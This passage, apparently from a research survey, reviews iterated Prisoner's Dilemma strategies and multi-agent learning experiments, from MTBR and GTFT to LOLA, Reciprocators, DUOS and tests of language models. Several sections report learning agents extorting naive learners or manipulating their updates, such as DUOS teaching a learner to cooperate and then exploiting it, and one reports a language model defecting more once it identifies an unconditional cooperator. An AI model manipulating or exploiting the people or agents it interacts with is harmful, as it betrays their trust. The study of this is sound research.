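MTBR is thus TFT with two kinds of forgiveness. If only one of two MTBR players defects in the first round, both cooperate from the second round on. If both defect in the first round, they cooperate from the third round on. Two TFT players would take turns defecting forever in the first case and would both defect forever in the second.

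Su and colleagues tested MTBR with Axelrod's payoffs. When they added it to the seven mentor strategies, every strategy's average payoff rose, and MTBR came a close second to GradualTFT. They then let strategies spread by imitation in a population of 7,500 that also included eight zero-determinant strategies. MTBR took over the whole population, and the average payoff reached 2.938, compared with 2.900 in a similar population without it.

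That figure is almost exactly what random openings allow. Over 20 rounds, two MTBR players average 3 if both open with cooperation, 2.975 if only one does and 2.8 if neither does. The average weighted by how often each case occurs is 2.9375.

The result held under many changes. MTBR still won in about 90 per cent of runs when matches lasted 1,000 rounds, and GTFT won the rest. When a tenth of strategy changes were random, MTBR kept about 77 per cent of the population. Another simulation of the donation game included CURE, the friendly rival that keeps a running count of defections. In that simulation, MTBR took over the whole population when the benefit was twice the cost, and reached about 98 per cent when it was 1.5 times the cost. MTBR did less well in snowdrift games where taking turns exploiting each other yields at least as much as mutual cooperation.

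### Checking the strategy against AllD

The second rule gives AllD a way to exploit MTBR. The table shows the first eight rounds if MTBR opens with cooperation.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTBR | C | C | D | D | C | D | D | C |
| AllD | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| AllD's total lead | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 20 |

From round 3 on, MTBR repeatedly defects twice and then cooperates once against AllD. In every three rounds AllD gets 5 + 1 + 1 and MTBR gets 0 + 1 + 1, so their long-run averages are 7/3 and 2/3. MTBR falls behind by about 1.67 points a round, slightly more than the 1.5 that GTFT loses when it forgives 30 per cent of defections. All-or-none falls into the same cycle. This is a losing cycle in the graph test, so neither strategy is a rival.

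MTBR is a partner, however. Su and colleagues prove this for a wide range of payoffs, and it is easy to check for Axelrod's. The first rule lets Bob exploit MTBR in both of the first two rounds, but this doesn't affect his long-run average. After exploiting it in round 2 or later, he must either let it exploit him or go through two rounds of mutual defection before he can exploit it again. He averages 2.5 a round the first way and 7/3 the second, both less than the 3 he would get by cooperating.

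The bonus for not losing could have discouraged the second rule, but it was tiny against a constant defector, where it was most needed, because it is a share of the learner's own average payoff. With the training payoffs, a learner who always defects against AllD earns a bonus of 0.02 a round. Following MTBR's three-round cycle instead lowers its total reward from 0.1 to about 0.05 a round. If an offer of peace succeeds, the reward rises to 2 a round. Given these rewards, offering peace every third round is a sensible gamble, even though each failed offer gives the defector 2.9 points more than mutual defection would.

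AllD was not one of the mentors, but Hold-a-Grudge behaves like AllD once it has seen a defection. Su and colleagues list Hold-a-Grudge among the "AllD-like" strategies they tested. If MTBR's random opening move is a defection and Hold-a-Grudge's is cooperation, MTBR gains 5 points in the first round, but Hold-a-Grudge then exploits it in seven of the next 19 rounds and wins the match 47 to 17.

Su and colleagues reply that most strategies, including WSLS and GTFT, are vulnerable to AllD in direct play. They see the goal as finding strategies that earn a high average against varied opponents and resist invasion. By "outperform" they mean earning a higher average in a mixed population, not winning each match. MTBR meets that standard. In a 20-round match with random openings, AllD averages 2.4 against MTBR, while MTBR players average 2.94 against each other, so a few defectors in a large population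 would not spread. In a population of one AllD player and one MTBR player, AllD would earn more, 2.4 to 0.65.

MTBR's error correction also has a gap, because its first rule applies only in the second round. If one of two MTBR players makes an error later, they copy each other's moves and take turns exploiting each other, as two TFT players would. A second error by either player leads back to cooperation, because the second rule ends mutual defection after two rounds. When errors are rare, the pair therefore spends half of a very long match cooperating and half alternating. Each player averages 2.75, so by these rules MTBR is not efficient.

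Most of this does not show up in short matches. If one move in a hundred is a slip, about two thirds of 20-round matches contain no slips, and MTBR stayed well ahead in simulations at that rate. When one move in twenty was a slip, MTBR shared the population with GTFT, which can recover from a slip at any point in a match.

### Fast and slow learners

Agents can also learn probabilities directly, by making small changes that raise their payoff. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 such agents. Each cooperated with probability p after the co-player cooperated and with probability q after the co-player defected. In every step, each agent played all the others, then moved p and q in the direction that raised its own average payoff fastest. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1/2 and raised the co-player's by 1.

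When all the learners had the same learning rate, and so took steps of similar size from the same starting point, the population ended at AllD. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 around the same average of 0.2, the population moved towards GTFT, with p close to 1 and q close to 1/2.

An agent gains from cooperating only if others cooperate more in response. If Alice raises her rate of cooperation slightly, Bob's rate rises by his p − q times as much. She loses c for each extra cooperation and gains b × (p − q) in return, so she benefits overall only if Bob's p − q is more than c/b, which is 1/2 here. At the start too few agents are this responsive, and everyone becomes less cooperative.

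Agents first stop forgiving defection, and q falls to almost zero across the population. Fast learners also lose much of their p. Slow learners adjust later, when most others are already defecting. A player who almost never sees cooperation has little to gain by changing how it responds to cooperation, so slow learners who began with a high p keep it. They end up close to TFT, and others can then gain by cooperating with them.

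Wolfe and Plotkin checked this explanation by changing the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. The mixed population still reached GTFT when they gave it equal, sufficiently low rates, and the uniform population still ended at AllD when they gave it varied rates. Varied learning rates therefore matter early on, when they preserve the responsive players.

Small random changes to the updates also led a population with equal learning rates to a strategy similar to GTFT, but two noisy learners on their own still ended in defection. In 500 simulations, populations with varied learning rates always became fully responsive again after random disturbances, while populations with equal rates never did.

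GTFT is not a rival strategy, because it can lose to a constant defector. At q = 1/2, the defector gets 0.5 a round, as much as each of two cooperators, while the GTFT player gets −0.25. The learners came close to TFT before reaching GTFT, but TFT's guarantee against losing gave them no reason to stay there. Against responsive players, each agent earns more by becoming more forgiving, until p − q has fallen to c/b. A co-player then earns the same whatever it does, so the incentive to change disappears.

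Geng and colleagues found a similar sequence when agents learned to choose among whole strategies of this kind instead of single moves. The agents went from AllD through TFT to GTFT, then cycled among GTFT, AllC and anti-tit-for-tat while cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent.

### Q-learners compared with people

People in the same situation tend to choose strategies that are harder to exploit than those of Q-learners. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the game. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set to 32, 40 or 48. The discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.95, and for people it was the chance that the game continued after each round. The human data came from 240 new participants and earlier experiments.

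Kasberger and colleagues trained each pair of algorithms until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion rounds. They repeated this 1,000 times for every version. People cooperated more than algorithms with standard settings and one round of memory in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was largest with R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, where people cooperated in about 60 per cent of rounds and the algorithms in 0.35 per cent.

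With 50 times as much random exploration of each table entry, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people when the discount factor was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48, the settings where cooperation was easiest to sustain. In the other versions of the game, people still cooperated more, and in several of them the difference grew.

People mostly chose AllD, TFT or Grim trigger. Where cooperation was most attractive, TFT and Grim trigger together accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of the estimated strategies. Both are friendly rivals in their basic forms if nobody makes mistakes, but the estimates also include variants with longer memories, some of which leave a defection unpunished.

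The algorithms hardly ever learned Grim trigger. Besides AllD and TFT, they often learned WSLS and a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the last round. Two copies of win-shift-lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The strategy is neither a partner nor a rival. It averages 18.5 against AllD, while AllD averages 37.5.

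This odd strategy can emerge because the two learners change together. Suppose both have been defecting and then happen to try cooperating at the same time. Each gets a good payoff and raises its estimate for cooperating after mutual defection. Defecting at that point would earn more, at least at first, but exploration may end before the learners have accurate estimates of what follows. Continued exploration made the strategy less common but did not eliminate it.

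Changing the training partners had a larger effect. When Kasberger and colleagues repeatedly matched each algorithm with different members of a larger group, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and Grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. A learner with a single fixed partner can settle on a strategy that works only with that partner.

### Automata trained to score

Training against a wide range of opponents doesn't by itself produce a rival. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Marc Harper and colleagues trained lookup tables, small neural networks and automata (one with 16 states) against more than 170 opponents. They trained the automata with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly changes the machines at random and keeps those that score best. The trained strategies won standard tournaments against all of these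 opponents.

Their training rewarded the average score across all opponents. An automaton could therefore lose to a few tough opponents and still have a high average if it scored well enough against the others. Neither the score nor the tournament rank shows whether this happened. The graph test could be used to check any of these automata for such losses, with the machine's states as nodes in place of recent histories.

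### Why random policies can only come close

Learners that adjust probabilities face a further obstacle, because friendly rivals must make some moves with probability 1. As with one round of memory, a friendly rival that remembers m rounds must always defect after m rounds of mutual defection and always cooperate after m rounds of mutual cooperation.

For m = 1, a strategy is a point in a four-dimensional cube, with one dimension for each probability. The two requirements fix two of the four coordinates, which leaves a two-dimensional face of the cube. This face has no volume (measure zero), so a randomly drawn strategy has zero probability of lying on it. The same is true for longer memories. The usual formulas for turning a learner's numbers into probabilities also never give exactly 0 or 1, so gradual training can approach a friendly rival but never reach it.

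Coming close may be enough. Suppose Alice cooperates with a small probability δ after mutual defection and goes back to defecting as soon as AllD exploits her. She then cooperates in a share of about δ of all rounds and falls behind by about

δ × (T − S)

points a round. With Axelrod's payoffs and δ = 0.01, this is 0.05 points. If she is slow to go back to defecting, the loss is larger.

MTBR corresponds to δ = 1, though only after two rounds of mutual defection. If it cooperated there with probability δ, its exact loss to AllD would be 5δ/(1 + 2δ) points a round. Lowering δ from 1 to 0.01 would reduce the loss from 1.67 to 0.05, but two copies that both open with defection would take about 50 rounds before either cooperated. Friendly rivals such as TFT-ATFT avoid this trade-off when errors are rare, because they recover from a single error without relying on δ.

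Wolfe and Plotkin's learners were exploitable because they approached the GTFT strategy, which loses 0.75 points a round to AllD. The requirement to keep p and q between 0.001 and 0.999 does not explain this, since the allowed strategy closest to TFT would lose only about 0.0015 points a round to AllD.

A larger problem is that agents trained on their own payoff have little incentive to avoid falling behind. When Alice cooperates against a defector, she falls 5 points further behind, but her own payoff drops by only 1, from P to S, and the other 4 points are Bob's gain. With the payoffs that Su and colleagues used for training, her own payoff drops by 0.1 while the gap grows by 3. Q-learners and automata can learn deterministic moves, so they avoid the measure-zero obstacle, but if their reward is their own score, they have the same weak incentive to stop offering cooperation to a defector.

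## Training experiments with agents that influence other learners

If Bob is learning, Alice's moves affect both his next move and the strategy he ends up with. An ordinary learner ignores the second effect. Agents trained to use it discovered extortion, but when trained with each other, they often ended up cooperating.

### What an ordinary learner leaves out

Several of these experiments use the payoffs T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, so a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the co-player 2. Early in training, the agents hardly respond to each other, so neither gains by cooperating and both learn to defect, as Wolfe and Plotkin's equal-rate learners did.

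With these payoffs, Bob gains from cooperating more often only if Alice's probability of cooperating after he cooperates exceeds her probability after he defects by more than 1/2. Alice could therefore lead Bob to learn to cooperate more, rather than less, by making her cooperation depend more on his. An ordinary learner in her place doesn't take this effect into account, because it treats Bob's strategy as fixed.

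In symbols, let a and b stand for the two strategies and V(a, b) for Alice's payoff. An ordinary learner changes a in the direction ∂V/∂a. A learning-aware agent assumes that Bob will shift his strategy by some amount Δb, which depends on a, and tries to raise V(a, b + Δb). Its gradient has a second term:

∂V/∂a + (∂V/∂b) × (∂Δb/∂a).

The new term is how much Alice gains from a change in Bob's strategy, multiplied by how much she influences that change.

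Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced this idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA, 2018). Two LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary learners ended up defecting. But to calculate the second term, a LOLA agent has to know or estimate its co-player's strategy and learning rule.

### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, removed that requirement by letting the agent watch its co-player learn. The co-player is a naive learner, which ignores its influence on others. It plays 20 batches of 16 parallel ten-round matches and updates its strategy after each batch. The learning-aware agent remembers what happened in earlier matches and updates only after all 20 batches.

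Giving each move the right credit takes some care. One move has only a small effect on Bob's update, since he averages over 16 matches, but the update then affects all 16 matches in the next batch. Meulemans and colleagues derive the correct credit for a move, which is

1/16 × (Alice's payoff in the rest of this match) + 1/16 × (her payoff in all later batches, added up over the 16 matches).

An earlier method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), gives the first part 16 times as much weight. The immediate gain from defecting then outweighs the benefit of influencing Bob. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with that weighting, the whole group ended up defecting.

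To find out why learning awareness leads to cooperation, they also studied agents with one round of memory, whose payoffs and gradients they could calculate exactly. They varied who trained with whom:

1. A learning-aware agent trained against naive learners came to extort them, even if it began by always defecting. Its strategy closely resembled Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies.
2. Two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other, and both became cooperative.
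3. In a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with one another. In a group without naive learners, they defected.

The second result follows because a player facing a fixed extortioner earns most by cooperating. When two extortioners meet, each gives the other this incentive, so even an ordinary gradient leads both towards cooperation.

Naive learners are needed to start this, because when two agents always defect, neither has a reason to change. Training against naive learners rewards Alice for responding to what her co-player does, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium in the mixed group.

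Mutual TFT isn't an equilibrium there either. Agents that began with TFT, a friendly rival, moved away from it because they were rewarded for influencing naive learners, and a different strategy could teach those learners to cooperate faster. The new strategies still cooperated fully with each other.

The same two pressures explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates its co-player taking a few naive learning steps, after which the simulated co-player still resembles a real LOLA agent. With 20 steps it no longer does, and the agents learn to extort and earn little when they play each other.

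In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently tried to repeat the work and succeeded only in part. No code had been released, so they rebuilt the method from its description. Their version learned to extort naive learners even faster than the original, but agents trained in a mixed group did not learn to cooperate. Their reconstruction may have differed from the original in some detail, or cooperation may depend on settings that are hard to get right.

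### Learning within a single match

In these experiments, Meulemans and colleagues decided in advance which agents would be naive and which learning-aware. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that one kind of agent can play both roles. Each agent is a small recurrent network that reads all the moves and payoffs so far in a match. It acts as a fast learner because it adapts to its co-player during the match, without any change to its weights. Training changes the weights between matches, and this slower process can discover ways to influence the fast one.

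Each match lasts 100 rounds. Each agent plays half of its matches against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one player. The random player has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, all drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent is not told which kind of co-player it is facing.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, a standard one called advantage actor-critic and Predictive Policy Improvement, which learns to predict how matches unfold and favours moves that lead to higher payoffs over the next 15 simulated rounds. With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten random seeds.

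Two changes to the design each led to mutual defection:

- When the agents were told at the start what co-player they faced, including a memory-one player's exact probabilities, they no longer had to work it out during the match.
- When there were no memory-one players, the agents had no varied opponents to adapt to.

Weis and colleagues then rebuilt the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against random memory-one players, and it learned to find the best reply to each one within a match. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by making it cooperate on unequal terms.

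The new agent averaged about 0.9 points a round when trained by Predictive Policy Improvement and about 1.25 when trained by actor-critic. Weis and colleagues don't give the frozen agents' payoffs as numbers, but those facing the actor-critic agent can have averaged at most about 0.5. A player can average more than 1 only by exploiting the other player, whose average falls by at least 0.5 for each 0.25 points the exploiter gains above 1.

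Finally, two of these extortioners trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a match, and training then strengthened this shift. This stage was less reliable with actor-critic, where the agents in some of the five seeds moved towards cooperation but later fell back into defection.

### Cooperation that depends on being exploitable

In this account, agents cooperate because each of them can be exploited. The random players force an agent to keep adapting, which lets the other agent exploit it, and the two agents' attempts to exploit each other cancel out. A rival strategy would stop this process because the other agent could not exploit it.

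To see why, suppose Alice extorts with a factor of 3, so her gain over mutual defection is three times Bob's. If Bob plays a rival strategy, he never earns less than she does in the long run. Both conditions can hold only if Alice and Bob each earn no more than they would from mutual defection.

Learners can cooperate without exploitable partners. If Bob plays a fixed friendly rival strategy such as TFT, an ordinary learner earns most by cooperating with him. Exploitability matters in these experiments because no agent starts with such a strategy, and the prospect of extortion first draws the agents away from defection.

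Agents that cooperate with each other after training may still be open to exploitation by other opponents. Weis and colleagues tested only the frozen agent from the first stage against a newly trained exploiter, and the frozen agent lost. The agents from the full mixed training had played against other learners and random memory-one players, none of them trained to beat a finished agent.

The random players give agents some practice against defectors. Early in the mixed training, agents already defected often against memory-one players that weren't responsive the way TFT is. But a player whose four response probabilities are all below 0.1 appears only once in 10,000 draws, and a skilled extortioner would be even rarer.

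Meulemans and colleagues tested their agents against one other kind of agent designed to influence learners, trained with M-FOS, and got the M-FOS agents to cooperate. But these were weak opponents, since M-FOS failed in the same study to learn how to influence even naive learners. The result is therefore little evidence of how their agents would do against a capable exploiter.

### People who refuse to give in

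An extortioner profits only if its co-player gives in, and people often don't. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. They didn't know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program.

Two of the programs were extortionate, and the other two were generous zero-determinant strategies, which let the co-player earn more than the program until both cooperate fully. All four gave people a reason to cooperate in every round.

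The game used Axelrod's payoffs, with each point worth 10 cents. The strongly extortionate program, with an extortion factor of 3, averaged 1.92 points a round, and the students who faced it averaged about 1.28. The strongly generous program averaged 2.37, and the students who faced it about 2.80. The milder extortionate program averaged 2.08, and the milder generous one 2.35.

The extortionate programs won every match, but the generous ones earned over 18 per cent more because people cooperated with them in 67.7 per cent of rounds, compared with 34.2 per cent for the extortionate programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs never cooperated.

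Students lost points by refusing to cooperate. A student who always cooperated with the strong extortioner would have averaged 1.91 points instead of 1.28, but the program would have earned 3.73 instead of 1.92. Hilbe and colleagues estimate that each 10-percentage-point drop in a person's cooperation rate reduced that person's score by about 0.11 points a round and the extortioner's by 0.29.

The students may have had too little time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, since the generous programs were just as complicated and people learned to cooperate with them. More than half of the students also said afterwards that a wish for equal outcomes had affected their choices.

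Xingru Chen and Feng Fu defined this resistance mathematically in *Outlearning extortioners* (2023). They call a strategy unbending if an extortioner playing against it maximises its own payoff by offering an equal split. Generous zero-determinant strategies are one example.

Suppose Bob's strategy makes his shortfall from 3 points always twice Alice's. He can do this by cooperating with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 after CC, CD, DC and DD, with his own move listed first. If Alice tries to extort him, both payoff relations have to hold at once, and together they fix the result:

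| Alice's extortion factor | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal split) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

The more Alice demands, the less she gets, so she should ask for an equal split. But Bob earns less than she does until she concedes, and if she never does, he has no protection. A constant defector averages 1.89 against Bob's strategy, while Bob averages 0.78. A friendly rival such as TFT is stricter: it leaves an extortioner with 1 point a round for any extortion factor above 1, and earns no less than the extortioner.

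### Reciprocators

Training can also reward an agent for returning favours and retaliating. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) call such agents Reciprocators in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. A Reciprocator's training reward combines its own payoff with a bonus that depends on how the two players have treated each other.

The bonus depends on influence, which compares the effect of a player's actual move with the average effect of the moves that player might have made. Alice keeps a running balance of Bob's influence on her minus her influence on him. In each round, her bonus is the balance so far multiplied by the influence of her current move on him, so she earns a bonus for helping Bob when the balance is positive and for hurting him when it is negative.

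For example, suppose each player cooperates half the time, cooperating gives the other player 2 points, and we look only at immediate effects. A cooperative move then has an influence of +1, and a defection has an influence of −1. If Bob exploits Alice, her balance falls to −2. If she defects in the next round while he cooperates, she gets a bonus of (−2) × (−1) = 2 and the balance returns to zero. In this simple case, the balance works like CURE's running count of defections.

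Zhou and colleagues ran a round-robin of learning agents in a game where each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. The agents included LOLA and M-FOS, along with M-MAML, which searches for a good strategy to start learning from. Each cell below gives the agent's average score, then its co-player's.

| Co-player | Reciprocator, co-player | Naive learner, co-player |
|---|---|---|
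| Naive learner | −1.03, −1.06 | −1.98, −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.05, −1.08 | −1.52, −1.30 |
| M-MAML | −1.05, −1.13 | −1.28, −1.25 |
| M-FOS | −1.06, −0.98 | −1.88, −0.65 |

The Reciprocator reached near-full cooperation with all of these opponents. Only M-FOS outscored it, by 0.08 points a round, whereas M-FOS outscored the naive learner by 1.23. M-FOS had a large advantage because it had practised on thousands of simulated training runs against its opponents.

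But the bonus fades once Bob's behaviour becomes predictable, because his moves no longer differ from what is expected of him and his measured influence drops to zero. In a separate experiment, the bonus faded after a naive learner settled into cooperation, and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner for the ordinary payoff. The naive learner then defected more, the bonus returned, and so did cooperation. The bonus would also fade against a constant defector, so the agent's only reason to defect would be its own payoff.

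The Reciprocator did much worse in a tournament run by Lee and colleagues. It earned less than its co-player in all eight pairings, and even the naive learner beat it, by 1.93 to 1.08 with Axelrod's payoffs. Lee and colleagues used the released code because agents built from the published formula failed to influence naive learners in any of eight trial runs. Zhou and colleagues used exact payoffs in their round-robin, whereas the tournament scored 50 matches of 20 rounds. The resistance to exploitation in the first experiment evidently does not carry over to every setting.

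### Switching between cooperation and defection

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, train an agent that can cooperate and punish without seeing its co-player's payoffs. The agent learns to predict how the co-player will respond to each of its possible moves. It estimates the co-player's payoff as what it would earn itself if their roles were reversed. Its cooperative policy maximises its own value plus a multiple of this estimate, and its defecting policy maximises its own value minus a multiple of it.

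Their Prisoner's Dilemma has T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose the multiple is 1, and consider a single round in which Alice expects Bob to defect. The cooperative policy adds Bob's payoff to hers, so cooperating is worth 0 + 4 and defecting 1 + 1, and she cooperates. She would also cooperate if she expected Bob to cooperate, because 3 + 3 is more than 4 + 0. The defecting policy subtracts Bob's payoff, so cooperating is worth 0 − 4 and defecting 1 − 1, and she defects. These values are her leads over Bob in the payoff-difference game, so under this policy she tries only to avoid falling behind him.

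The cooperative policy was easy to exploit when used alone. It averaged 0.7 points a round against an agent trained to maximise its own payoff with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), while the PPO agent averaged 3.7. The cooperative policy was also exploited in a repeated Traveller's Dilemma, where two players name numbers and the player with the lower number earns a bonus. It averaged 4.9 in that game, and the PPO agent averaged 8.5.

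The full agent switches between the two policies. It adds up how much less it gets from Bob's moves than it would expect to get from a cooperative player's. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of rounds, resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

PPO learned to cooperate with this agent. The two agents' combined payoff reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO agents. The result was the same whether Morri and colleagues trained the switching agent's policies beforehand or let it learn them during play against PPO. They report only the combined payoff, but with a total that high, at most one round in 200 can have had only one agent cooperating. Neither can have exploited the other much, since their average payoffs can't have differed by more than 0.02.

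PPO cooperated because it was maximising its own payoff, and defecting no longer increased that payoff. The experiment included no opponent that would keep defecting even when this lowered its own payoff. Like Lerer and Peysakhovich's policy-switching agent, this agent ends its punishments whatever Bob does, so it is not a rival.

Punishment also helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a game that Meulemans and colleagues introduced. Two players collect apples, which grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river, and each player can freeze the other for a few steps. Two PPO agents earned a combined 14 points. A PPO agent paired with the switching agent earned a combined 16, and one paired with the purely cooperative agent earned a combined 18, but results varied so much between runs that these differences are uncertain. The harder problem in this game is dividing the work, and freezing a partner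 stops it from cleaning.

### Learning the learning rule itself

Lee and colleagues trained the rule by which an agent learns. In their method, DUOS, the agent plays a memory-one strategy for 20 rounds. A second network then takes the agent's payoffs and both players' moves as input, and outputs how much to raise or lower each of the strategy's probabilities of cooperating. The network is not given the co-player's strategy or learning rule.

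The second network was trained to maximise the agent's payoff over a whole series of matches. At first it played against copies of itself, naive learners, and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. In six later rounds of training, Lee and colleagues added new opponents trained to earn as much as possible against the current rule.

They then entered DUOS in the tournament where the Reciprocator had done badly. The other entrants included several agents trained to influence naive learners and two, LOLA-OM and POLA-OM, that estimate a co-player's strategy from its moves. The tournament used Axelrod's payoffs.

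| Co-player | DUOS | Co-player's average | Lead of DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 | −0.27 |
| M-FOS, history-based version | 1.83 | 2.09 | −0.26 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 | −0.20 |
| Rebuilt version of Meulemans and colleagues' method | 1.61 | 1.62 | −0.02 |
| LOLA-OM | 2.58 | 2.76 | −0.18 |
| POLA-OM | 1.28 | 1.48 | −0.20 |
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 | +3.07 |
| Reciprocator | 2.53 | 1.82 | +0.71 |

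DUOS lost six of its eight pairings but had the highest average score, 2.18, with LOLA-OM second at 1.96. Much of the lead came from exploiting the naive learner. Without that pairing, DUOS would have averaged about 1.93.

The naive learner lost because DUOS first taught it to cooperate and then took advantage of it. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. When Lee and colleagues replayed the series with DUOS using its final strategy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds by the last match, and DUOS averaged 1.42 instead of 3.96.

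A player with a fixed rival strategy is safe from this kind of manipulation because a co-player can't change that strategy. A learner is vulnerable even if its current strategy is a rival, because its next update can replace that strategy with a less safe one.

Two copies of DUOS cooperated almost completely by the end and averaged 2.93 over the whole series. This was partly a result of the training. When DUOS played itself, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of both payoffs, so the copies shared a goal.

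Training against exploiters made no clear difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Afterward, a newly trained exploiter earned 0.08 points a round more than TFT would have earned against the rule, compared with 0.11 before. That change is well within the variation between runs. The measure counts only the exploiter's earnings, so it doesn't show how far DUOS could fall behind.

The benefit was clear in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The exploiter's advantage fell from 0.38 to 0.14, and DUOS went from winning three of its six pairings to winning all six. In a zero-sum game, any gain in a player's payoff is an equal loss for its opponent, so training for payoff also trains an agent not to lose.

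The two goals conflicted most in a snowdrift game with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. The rule trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma rarely cooperated with M-FOS, which nearly always defected, so DUOS averaged 0.11 and M-FOS 0.30. A rule trained on the snowdrift game itself learned to cooperate even when M-FOS defected, which raised DUOS's average to 0.98 and M-FOS's to 3.87.

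## Tests of language models in repeated games

The agents in those experiments started with no knowledge of the game, but a large language model can play from a written description of the rules and has been trained on decades of writing about tit-for-tat. Researchers have asked these models for one move at a time or for a complete strategy, and have compared the models with each other and with people.

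A test of friendly rivalry would need two parts. The first would pair a model with a copy of itself, force an occasional wrong move and check whether both players return to cooperation. The second would pair the model with a co-player that tries to finish ahead and check whether it succeeds. A model could get a good average score against a fixed pool of opponents and still fail both parts.

### Choosing one move at a time

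Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, ran seven tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs. In six of them, two language models competed with ten classic strategies, including TFT, Grim trigger and WSLS. The prompt for each move gave the rules, the chance that the match would end after each round, and up to 20 past moves. After each of five phases, strategies with above-average scores tended to gain copies.

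When a match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 87.6 per cent of its moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85.2 per cent. At 75 per cent, when the average match had 1.33 rounds, GPT-4o mini's rate rose to 95.7 per cent and Gemini's fell to 2.2 per cent. The number of Gemini players grew from 2 to 16 of the 24, while no GPT-4o mini players were left by the third phase. These figures don't show who won when two players met, and the head-to-head tables for WSLS and Grim trigger list Gemini's scores but not its co-players'.

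Payne and Alloui-Cros also recorded how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. Treating these four rates as a memory-one strategy gives a rough estimate of both properties. After one of two copies defects by mistake, both cooperate in the next round with probability p2 × p3. Against AllD, the strategy cooperates in a fraction p4 / (1 − p2 + p4) of rounds and loses each of those rounds by 5 points. The table gives these estimates for the seventh tournament, in which three models played one another, a random player and a program that estimates its opponent's strategy.

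| Model | Cooperates after CC, CD, DC, DD | Chance that two copies both cooperate right after a slip | Loss to AllD per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.992, 0.091, 0.159, 0.151 | 1.4% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.996, 0.473, 0.323, 0.163 | 15% | 1.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.987, 0.626, 0.647, 0.397 | 41% | 2.57 |

If these rates held against every co-player, the model most likely to repair a slip would lose the most to a constant defector (AllD), and the strictest model would rarely repair a slip at once. But the rates are averages over all co-players, and the models could respond to more than one past round, so any of them might have defected more steadily against AllD. None of the tournaments included AllD or accidental moves.

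Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, did measure margins. They entered language models, whose versions the main text does not name, in a tournament with 240 classical strategies. Each pair played 20 matches, which either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. The models' wins and their lead in points both grew as play went on, though more slowly against adaptive strategies. The lead is an average over the whole pool, not a lead over each opponent.

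Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Against fixed strategies, the models cooperated in 81.4 per cent of moves and had a payoff of 4.25. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 a round. According to the introduction, the models adapted to a changed opponent more slowly than people did, but in the results table the models took 3.7 rounds and the people, of whom there were only ten, took 5.4.

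A model may also work out its opponent's strategy and change its own behaviour. In an example game from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B faced an unconditional cooperator (AllC) without being told so. The researchers estimated the model's belief about its opponent after each sentence of its reasoning. Once the model had identified the opponent as AllC, its probability of defecting rose sharply. A friendly rival can exploit AllC, as CAPRI does, but adapting to each co-player also exposes a learner to extortion.

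### Writing a whole strategy

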